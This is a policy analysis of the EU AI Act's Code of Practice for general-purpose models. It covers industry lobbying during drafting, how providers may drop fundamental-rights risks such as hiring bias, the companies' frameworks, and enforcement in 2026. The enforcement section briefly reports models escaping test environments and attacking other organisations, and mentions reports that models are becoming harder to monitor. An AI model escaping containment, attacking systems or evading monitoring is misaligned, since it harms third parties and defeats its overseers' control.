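Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which defends press freedom, left the drafting on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* gives its two reasons as the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the industry's "overwhelming influence in the process". RSF was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said "We have not been heard" and that the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers of AI to reliable information.

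The complaint had some basis, because the third draft had just removed elections from the description of manipulation and left "false content" on the optional list.

Other groups were just as angry but stayed in the drafting process. The European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025) reports a letter of 21 March in which organisations of journalists, translators and writers called the draft "toxic" and "industry-friendly". One of the three, the European Writers' Council, signed the joint letter days later and continued to complain about the procedure. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let the drafters claim the groups' approval, but that if the groups left, the minimum standards might fall further.

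### Industry's access to the drafters

Model providers belonged to the working groups like other participants, but also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gave the reason that the Code was addressed mainly to those companies. In its call for participants, the Commission had promised to draw up minutes of the workshops and make them available to everyone in the drafting.

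Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that other participants never received the minutes. Its investigation found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations had no access. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told those present that only minor changes were still possible. According to the AI Office's calendar, providers had their fourth round of workshops that week.

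Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the findings, telling Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels." But the AI Office itself described the provider workshops as taking place "in addition to" the meetings for all participants, which is hard to reconcile with Regnier's claim. The Commission could have made a stronger argument by pointing out that the Act gives civil society only a supporting role in drawing up a code. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement might be a compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society more than the Act required and gave providers direct access in return.

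The investigation's most important finding for fundamental rights is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the mandatory list to the optional one. They made the request in two confidential papers sent to member states. The third draft made this change.

This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, and it makes it plausible, but does not prove, that they influenced the drafters. The drafters gave legal reasons for the change, which Article 3(65) supports to some extent. Industry also failed to get other things it wanted, such as the removal of external risk assessments. The Hugging Face platform, which was on the list of invited providers, had criticised the emphasis on catastrophic risks, so the companies in these workshops did not all want the same Code.

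Corporate Europe Observatory also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the drafting: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. According to the group's sources, the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the think tank's paying members included the largest technology companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancy firms in June 2025.

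Access to the drafting seems to have become more unequal towards the end. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing phase. In July, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes.

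### The complaint that the drafts went too far

Companies and their associations thought the drafts asked for too much. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected to "burdensome external risk assessments" and to transparency duties that CCIA considered a threat to trade secrets. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, another lobby group, said the third draft was somewhat better but still went beyond the Act. Both spoke to Kroet for *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. In the same article, Lazaro Cabrera complained that the third draft left the most serious risks to rights optional.

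Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) made the overreach argument on legal grounds, warning that the Code could undermine the Act it was supposed to explain.

Both sides could be right, because they were mostly discussing different parts of the text. Papadopoulos's example was mandatory third-party assessment, which Article 55 does not expressly require. Rights groups were concerned about which risks providers had to assess. A code can impose stricter procedures than the Act while covering fewer risks. Both sides would have had reason to object to a code that made companies pay outside experts to test for four risks but let them decide whether discrimination counted as a risk.

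### What the groups asked for and what they got

The table compares the main demands of spring 2025 with the Code of July 2025.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop treating rights as a "potential consideration" | Signatories of the joint letter | Granted: rights are one of five types of risk |
| Make the assessment of risks to rights compulsory | Signatories of the joint letter, CAIDP, WITNESS | Partly granted: providers must look for such risks, but decide whether any is systemic |
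| Cover child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Signatories of the joint letter | Partly granted: both are examples that providers must draw upon |
| Drop the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities | Signatories of the joint letter | Refused, though a model's reach now counts towards systemic risk |
| Make outside assessment the default for all general-purpose models | WITNESS | Mostly refused: the duties cover only systemic-risk models, with exceptions |
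| Require more public transparency | CAIDP, WITNESS | Mostly refused: authorities can request a model's documentation, but the public cannot |
| Add concrete protection for reliable information | RSF | Mostly refused, though manipulation again includes threats to democracy |

The joint letter ended by asking the drafters to include rights "in the list of types of systemic risk". The drafters met this request as literally worded. But the signatories had also objected that the mandatory list left rights out, and the drafters did not restore discrimination to that list.

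CDT Europe had earlier wanted the words "large-scale" and "illegal" removed from the mandatory entry on discrimination, and they disappeared when the whole entry was dropped. A provider that does assess discrimination can therefore no longer cite the Code to justify testing only for clearly unlawful bias.

The rights groups' share in this result is difficult to determine. The new types of risk follow the five interests in Article 3(65), which the lawmakers had insisted on in their letter. The lawmakers also had more power than the rights groups, because Parliament supervises the Commission and would later have to deal with any changes to the Act. The clearest trace of the rights groups' own arguments is the statement that a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's reach, although the lawmakers had also mentioned reach.

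### Reactions to the final Code

According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Benifei said that the lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. Model providers had also obtained important concessions, Benifei said, so the providers had no excuse not to follow the Code. Yet Benifei also joined the parliamentarians who protested about the late changes. They objected to weaker provisions on risk assessment and to the removal of elements of public transparency, and they still thought the Code narrowed the Act.

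In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS welcomed a "more balanced" text and a clearer approach to systemic risk, but regretted that private interests had taken priority over requests for stronger rights protection. Its assessment is too generous in places. It says the Code requires publicly accessible documentation of a model's architecture and design, whereas Andrews reports that providers have to supply information intended for the authorities only when the authorities request it.

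CCIA still found the Code too prescriptive and outside the scope of the Act. Virkkunen said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." The Parliament's research service described the response as mixed. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, noted that civil society acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied, and that Meta had refused to sign. The signatories of the joint letter had feared that the drafters would weaken the Code to win as many companies as possible, but any such concessions failed to persuade Meta.

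### The Advisory Forum and the prospect of a review

Once the drafters had finished, rights groups lost their regular channel to the people in charge of the Code. Article 67 of the Act provides for a permanent channel, an Advisory Forum in which industry, academia and civil society advise the Commission and the member states. The Forum did not exist yet when some reports in 2025, including De La Feld's, used its name for the participants in the drafting. Applications for the Forum closed in September 2025, and for months nothing happened. On 29 April 2026, ECNL (2026) and other organisations and researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, about the delay and the lack of information. EDRi, which had not signed the joint letter of 2025, publicised this one.

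The Forum met for the first time on 19 June 2026. According to FRA (2026), it has 174 members, whom the Commission selected from more than 700 applicants for two-year terms, and five permanent members, including FRA itself, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) puts the number of non-profit representatives at 36 of the 174, about a fifth, although the Act requires balanced representation. Because of the delay, the Forum also missed the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

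On 16 November 2026 the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the whole Act, elected two co-chairs for two years. Lazaro Cabrera, one of the sharpest critics of the third draft, represents non-commercial interests. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company, represents commercial ones. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members also adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

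The position gives rights groups more standing than they had during the drafting, but the Forum can only advise, and another body, the Scientific Panel, specialises in systemic risk. The Panel has 60 independent experts, and its work covers general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Companies that have signed the Code also have a Signatory Taskforce, which has met at least four times.

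The alliance between rights and safety groups has not become permanent. In November 2026, The Future Society and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's heads of government with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, to demand full enforcement of the Act and the Code. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter was about cyberattacks and loss of control, and safety organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament backed it. The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about their own models. This would help rights groups too, because it would be as useful for checking claims about bias as claims about hacking.

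The Code itself could change in two ways. Marcelin and Apraxine note that the AI Office may arrange a review in light of emerging standards, but no such standards exist yet for general-purpose models. WITNESS has asked for the three chapters to be updated separately, which would allow changes to the safety chapter without reopening the dispute over copyright.

The other route is to obtain a finding that the Code requires less than the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts some providers from recording energy use that the Act requires them to document. She has asked the Commission to explain the apparent discrepancies (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission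 for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The case does not concern discrimination or privacy, and the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to change the Code, but rights groups could make the same kind of complaint about the list of risks.

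## What the final Code requires for a rights risk and what has been done

A company that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a systemic-risk model on the market. Samwald and colleagues set out four steps: the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The later steps apply only to the risks identified in the first, so a harm to fundamental rights that the company leaves out at the start gets no further analysis.

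In an invented case, employers use a new model to screen 5 million job applications in a year, and 500,000 of these (10%) come from members of one ethnic minority. If the model treated these applicants fairly, it would shortlist 20% of them, but it shortlists only 17%. The gap of 3 percentage points keeps 15,000 people off a shortlist they should have been on. Nobody intended this, and each employer probably sees too few of the rejected applicants to notice a pattern.

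### The two routes in Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires every signatory to identify the four specified risks for every systemic-risk model. Any other risk, including discrimination, can enter the assessment only through a search.

In the first of the search route's three stages, the provider lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It must work from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 and draw on the examples there, which include non-discrimination. It would therefore struggle to defend leaving out hiring bias.

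A provider also has to consider general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has communicated. If the AI Office sent providers evidence that models discriminate in recruitment, they would therefore have to consider it, without any amendment to the Code. The Code also suggests surveys and community consultations to find out how models affect vulnerable groups, but a provider can choose other methods.

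Next, the provider analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list. The hiring case has several of the sources in Appendix 1.3: discriminatory bias, a large number of business users, and little human oversight if recruiters simply accept the model's shortlist. The harm increases with the model's reach, which counts towards systemic risk. But the harm builds up gradually, and the Code counts a risk as more likely to be systemic if it can materialise rapidly.

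The analysis must also cover the three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act. The hardest condition for hiring bias to meet is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

In the final stage, the provider decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

### Where the provider may stop

The provider can drop the hiring bias at this final stage. If it knows that its previous, much less capable model had the same 3-point gap, it can argue that the bias does not come from advanced capabilities and is not a systemic risk. If the older model's gap was only 1 point, the argument works only on the strict reading of "specific to". On the moderate reading, a bias that tripled from one model to the next is a good candidate for a systemic risk.

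The provider may not know either figure. The Code requires it to evaluate a model as part of analysing risks it has already identified, and Measure 2.1 does not require it to test for a risk before dropping it. The provider must use the relevant information it has, but it could lawfully have very little. This seems to be the procedure's weakest point for rights, because bias is usually invisible until somebody compares many decisions.

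Two of the Code's recitals somewhat limit the provider's freedom. When in doubt, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm. They should also extrapolate from current rates of adoption when they identify systemic risks. A provider would not be following that recital if it dismissed hiring bias because few employers used AI last year, even though the number was doubling every few months.

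A provider that drops the risk after a genuine analysis has kept its commitment under the Code. It could still be in breach of the Act, because following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. If the Commission decided that the hiring bias met the definition, the provider would have to defend its conclusion. Dropping the risk is therefore lawful only if the provider has read Article 3(65) correctly, and neither the Commission nor a court has yet settled how to read it. Dropping the risk does not change anyone's duties under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

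### Why the provider cannot drop a cyber risk

Under Measure 2.1(2), the same provider identifies cyber offence as a systemic risk because Appendix 1.4 lists it. This automatic route has no stage at which the provider considers whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider therefore cannot drop cyber offence by arguing that its model gives hackers no help they could not get from older models, even though it used the same argument to drop the hiring bias and the argument may be just as true here.

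The provider can still use the argument later as evidence that the risk is low. By then, the provider must have described how an attack might happen, tested the model, estimated the risk and compared the result with a limit it set in advance. The table shows how the duties differ.

| Duty | Hiring bias that the provider drops | Hiring bias that the provider identifies as systemic | Cyber offence |
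|---|---|---|---|
| Write scenarios (2.2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and estimate the risk (3.2 and 3.4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Set a limit (4.1) | No | Yes, as risk tiers or, if these are unsuitable, in another form | Yes, as risk tiers |
| Hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable (4.2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the risk in the Model Report (7.3) | Only the process of looking for risks | Yes, with test results | Yes, with test results |
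| Report serious incidents (9.3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Code offers providers one shortcut. They can treat a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a given risk if it poses no more of that risk than a model they have already assessed. They then have fewer duties, for example towards outside evaluators. But they must first write scenarios and run benchmarks, and the risk stays on their list.

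This difference does not depend on the number of victims. The provider can drop, without measuring it, a risk that denies 15,000 people a year a fair chance at a job, but it must test for a large-scale cyberattack that nobody has attempted. Testing for an attack before anybody suffers one makes sense because the damage could be enormous, but that does not explain why a provider may skip a test for bias.

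### What happens if the provider treats the bias as systemic

If the provider identifies the hiring bias as a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios that show how the harm might occur. One might describe a recruiter who pastes a hundred CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, and another a company that builds an automatic screening product and sells it to thousands of employers.

The provider then has to evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. For hiring, it could give the model equally good applications from the minority and from other groups and compare shortlisting rates. It would need about 2,600 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 20% to 17% at the 5% significance level. That is a small task for a company that trains such models. The provider should also test the model in realistic settings, since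 a model may assess a single CV fairly but treat the same candidate worse in a long list.

Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The provider can express the estimate as a rating such as "moderate" or as a range of numbers. In this case the harm is practically certain, because the test has already found the gap. As for severity, 15,000 people lose a place on a shortlist, and if one shortlisted candidate in five gets the job, about 3,000 of them miss out on a job. The Code's example of a numerical estimate multiplies a percentage by an amount of damage in euros, but the Code also permits "other adequate formats".

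Under Measure 4.1, the provider must have acceptance criteria, which are normally graded tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For a risk outside the mandatory list, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For instance, it might require that shortlisting rates for equally qualified groups differ by no more than 0.5 points. The Code does not set this figure, so the provider must choose and justify it.

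This standard is stricter than it looks. A gap of 0.5 points would still keep 2,500 people off shortlists, but the provider would need roughly 100,000 applications from each group to detect it as reliably as the 3-point gap. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

With a gap of 3 points, the model fails. The provider must then keep it off the market, restrict its use or improve it, and repeat the assessment. It could retrain the model, forbid customers from using it to rank candidates without human review, or give them a tool to check their results for bias. If retraining cut the gap to 0.3 points, the provider could release the model as long as this left a sufficient margin. The provider would then have complied with its own criteria, although about 1,500 people a year would still lose out.

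### What the AI Office and the public can see

The provider explains its assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. For each systemic risk it has identified, it must justify its estimate and supply the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a comparison with human performance where applicable. In the hiring case, the AI Office could then compare the model's bias with that of human recruiters, which may be worse.

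If the provider rejects the bias as a systemic risk, the AI Office receives much less information. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it looked for risks of the five types, but does not expressly require it to list the risks it rejected or give its reasons for rejecting them. A provider could describe the process in a page and report that it found no systemic risk beyond the four specified ones. Signatories have to keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessments and produce them on request, so the AI Office can ask for more, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

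Independent researchers' access to models also depends on which systemic risks the provider identifies. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models to study those risks after release, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A research group that wants to study hiring bias cannot rely on this commitment if the provider has dropped that risk. The joint letter from civil society groups predicted something close to this in March 2025.

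Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks, which describe how they manage systemic risk in general, and of their Model Reports, which each cover a particular model. Measure 10.2 requires these summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it lets signatories remove commercially sensitive information. A rejected job applicant could read both summaries and still not learn whether the provider had considered discrimination in recruitment.

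### Incident reports for breaches of rights law

A provider must report a serious incident to the AI Office if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to one, whether or not the provider has identified a risk to rights. The Act counts an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the provider has 15 days to make an initial report of such an infringement or of serious harm to a person's health. It has ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

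The word "indirectly" partly clarifies how far a provider must trace harm in someone else's product. A hiring tool that another company built on the model can lead to a reportable incident. The reporting duty also applies once the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, even if no court has ruled. The provider must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting them.

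If a university study revealed the 3-point gap, the provider would probably have to consider whether the employers had infringed EU anti-discrimination law. If it concluded that they probably had, it would report the harm, the affected group, the chain of events and its planned response. It would have to update the report at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

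The study would also require the provider to reconsider hiring bias, which it had dropped. Measure 2.1 requires a provider to consider serious incidents when it compiles its list of risks, so the provider would have to take this one into account in its next assessment. It could drop hiring bias again, but it would have to do so knowing about the gap.

Reporting works better for a single event, such as a death or the theft of a database, than for a statistical pattern. The 15,000 applicants lose their places over a whole year, and most never learn why. Until somebody compares the shortlisting rates, there may be no incident for the provider to discover. The duty to report is therefore a poor replacement for a test before release.

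### Who has accepted these commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code. Massin (2026) confirmed Google's 2025 signature in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, when the company joined a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. The Safety and Security chapter contains the procedure for risks to rights, so on these risks xAI has made the same commitments as the full signatories.

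Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, citing legal uncertainties in its public statement of July 2025. The Code's mandatory list of four specified risks therefore does not apply to it. If Meta provides a systemic-risk model in the EU, it has to work directly from the definition in Article 3(65), which gives fundamental rights the same status as public security. In theory, this makes it harder for Meta than for a signatory to justify assessing only those four risks.

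### What the providers' frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the company's framework under the Code. It names the four categories of systemic risk that the Code specifies: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression are not among them, and OpenAI does not explain why.

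The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which deals with catastrophic risks. OpenAI says "systemic" refers both to those risks and to systemic risks under the EU Act. Its working definition is "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses from a single incident, figures that come from the Californian law.

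Hiring bias could hardly meet that test. To reach $1 billion, each of the 15,000 applicants would have to lose about $67,000, and the losses would come from many separate decisions, not from one incident. OpenAI's definition merely "includes" such events, so it does not formally exclude slower, more widespread harm. But severe harm is not one of the three conditions in Article 3(65), and a company that looks mainly for disasters is unlikely to find discrimination.

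OpenAI's treatment of manipulation matters for rights too, because manipulation is the only entry on the mandatory list that mentions fundamental rights. OpenAI describes the risk in terms of influence operations, election interference and threats to democratic processes. It leaves out fundamental rights and the exploitation of protected characteristics, both of which the Code's entry includes.

It also calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It does not yet estimate the probability and severity of this risk, as it does for the other three, and it publishes tiers only for those three. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for every specified risk, so the public summary appears to fall short of the Code. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing before it. That may well be true, but the Code requires both testing and monitoring.

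Anthropic has made a similar choice about which risks to include. According to its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic too uses its framework for both the Californian law and other regulatory requirements. It separately lists "societal impacts like representation and discrimination" among the "other domains" it studies, along with child safety and election integrity. When it signed the Code, Anthropic emphasised catastrophic risks, particularly those from weapons of mass destruction.

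Anthropic's separate work on discrimination is evidence that model providers can assess such harm, but it does not show whether a bad result would affect a release. When a signatory identifies a risk as systemic, the Code requires it to set a limit and forbids it to proceed if the model exceeds that limit. A company is free to decide what to do about the results of research outside that procedure, however good the research is.

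A framework can name fundamental rights. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. The sample's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to any of the five interests in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights. Unlike OpenAI's definition, it gives a company's staff a reason to look for harm to rights.

The two companies may have assessed discrimination and concluded that it was not a systemic risk, as the Code allows. The AI Office receives their complete frameworks and may know more than the public does. A simpler explanation is that a company that wants one document for Europe and California has an incentive to build it around the risks that both sets of rules require it to cover, and discrimination is not one of them.

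### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 and began to do so within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies.

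Two incidents made safety urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the Hugging Face platform. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

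In October, the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found the documents the two companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". In November, according to Uuk's summary, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

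Formal proceedings could follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

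A case about hiring bias would not have that problem, since the harm would come from a model already on the market. But the Commission would have to prove that the bias was a systemic risk. For cyber offence and loss of control, it can cite Appendix 1.4 to show this, at least for companies that have signed the Code.

None of the requests that the Commission or the press has described concerns discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression. The closest are the questions about copyright, because Article 17 of the Charter protects intellectual property. But Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. Regulators have mainly used other laws to act against harm to rights from AI models, as the data protection authorities did when they investigated DeepSeek.

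Four months of enforcement is too short to show what the AI Office thinks about rights. With limited staff, it was bound to start with companies whose models had just attacked other organisations. Some of its questions, particularly those about outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, could also help with rights later. A provider that has to monitor how customers use its model is more likely to notice that thousands of them are using it to screen job applicants.

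Outside groups have pushed the Commission further in the same direction. In a November open letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluating models itself to imposing fines and removing models from the market. According to Uuk, the signatories wanted the EU to verify claims including the amount of computation and the results of evaluations. A provider's decision that discrimination is not a systemic risk is also such a claim, but it would be harder to check because there may be no test results behind it.

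The European Commission has also begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, deals with Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and by general principles of EU law, then turns the result into priorities and a checklist for companies. Commitment 8 affects rights only indirectly. It requires a company to assign people and resources to the systemic risks stemming from its models, so a company that has identified no risk to rights need not put anybody in charge of one.

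The same method would be more useful for Measure 2.1. The report's principles include *effet utile*, under which lawyers prefer the interpretation that gives a rule some practical effect. If a provider could always drop discrimination as a risk because weaker models discriminate too, the requirement to look for risks to fundamental rights would have little effect. Guidance from the AI Office could require a provider to measure a bias before dropping it and to give its reasons in the Model Report. Both requirements would fit the existing text, although a provider might object that having to give reasons goes beyond what Measure 7.3 expressly requires.

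The Commission's most concrete work on fundamental rights in the autumn of 2026 was a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain organisations must carry out before they use high-risk AI systems. Uuk reports that the Commission will accept comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. The obligation to carry out the assessments begins on 2 December 2027 and applies to the organisations that use the systems, not to the providers of the models inside them.

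## Whether other EU laws already cover the rights harms of AI models

The drafters' second reason for making rights risks optional in March 2025 was that they thought the GDPR, the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems would deal with these risks better.

The argument that other EU laws already cover these harms is about policy, because nothing in Article 3(65) exempts a risk that another law covers. The legislators said so explicitly when they wanted compliance with one law to count as compliance with another. Under Recital 118, a model built into a very large online platform is presumed to meet the corresponding duties of the AI Act, because the DSA already requires the platform to manage its risks, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The recital creates no such presumption for the GDPR.

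In March 2025, CDT checked the drafters' claim against each law and found gaps in every one. Some of its findings are out of date because the legislators have since amended the Act and the Commission has applied the DSA to a chatbot. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who has duties | When they apply | Whether they reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers and users of AI systems for listed purposes, or in regulated products | From 2 December 2027 (listed purposes) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Mostly only if one company provides both model and system |
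| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | Since 2018 | Yes for training; case by case for the finished model |
| DSA, systemic-risk rules | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Four months after designation | Only as part of the designated service |
| DMA | Large technology companies designated as "gatekeepers" | After designation | No duty to assess rights |

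### The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems

The high-risk rules seem to fit the hypothetical hiring case, in which a biased model keeps 15,000 applicants a year off shortlists. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an overview by the law firm DLA Piper, lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, along with education, credit, insurance, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. The maker of a CV-screening tool will have to manage its risks, check its data and make human oversight possible.

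But a product can contain a systemic-risk model without being high-risk. A dating app that shows members of one minority to fewer people is not on the high-risk list, and neither is an ordinary chatbot, even if a recruiter pastes CVs into it. DLA Piper notes that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose, so the recruiter's employer might become responsible for a chatbot it cannot inspect or retrain.

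Even for a listed use, the duties are poorly suited to bias that comes from the model. Under Article 9, the maker of a high-risk system must consider risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. CDT argues that this duty does not cover bias inside the model, because redesigning the tool does not change the model. This is slightly overstated, since the maker could choose another model, remove names from CVs or monitor shortlisting rates. But it would first have to know about the bias. CDT points out that the third draft required model providers to document how they detected biases, but not to share that documentation with downstream companies.

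Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check training data for bias. According to CDT, this duty covers an AI model only if the model's provider also provides the high-risk system that uses it.

Some organisations must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Other private employers have no such duty, even if they use AI to reject thousands of job applicants.

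The AI Office wrote the November 2026 draft template for these assessments with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Uuk reports that organisations will have to use the final version, send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment when relevant circumstances change. An accompanying notice explains who must carry out an assessment and how it relates to the provider's duties. The template should make the assessments more consistent, but it cannot extend Article 27 to more organisations.

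When the drafters relied on the high-risk rules in March 2025, those for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. In the hypothetical hiring case, about 20,000 people would lose a place on a shortlist during the delay. The legislators blamed missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

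Older products will stay outside the rules for longer. Recital 39 of the Omnibus confirms that if a type of system is lawfully on the market before the deadline, it can stay there and its maker can sell new copies until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

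### New permission to test for bias

The Omnibus also removed one obstacle to finding discrimination. To check whether a model treats people differently because of their ethnicity, religion or health, a company may need data about those characteristics, which the GDPR protects most strictly. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

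The legislators' stated reason was that harmful biases "could also arise in the case of other AI systems or models". This supports the rights groups' view that checking high-risk products is not enough.

Under this permission, a company may use sensitive data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under the safeguards of the original Act. It therefore cannot use real people's data if invented data, such as made-up job applications, would do. More importantly, Article 4a allows a model provider to look for bias but does not require it to. The Commission proposed this change in 2025, in a text that the Council of the European Union circulated, so it was not a response to the Grok scandal of early 2026.

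### Data protection law

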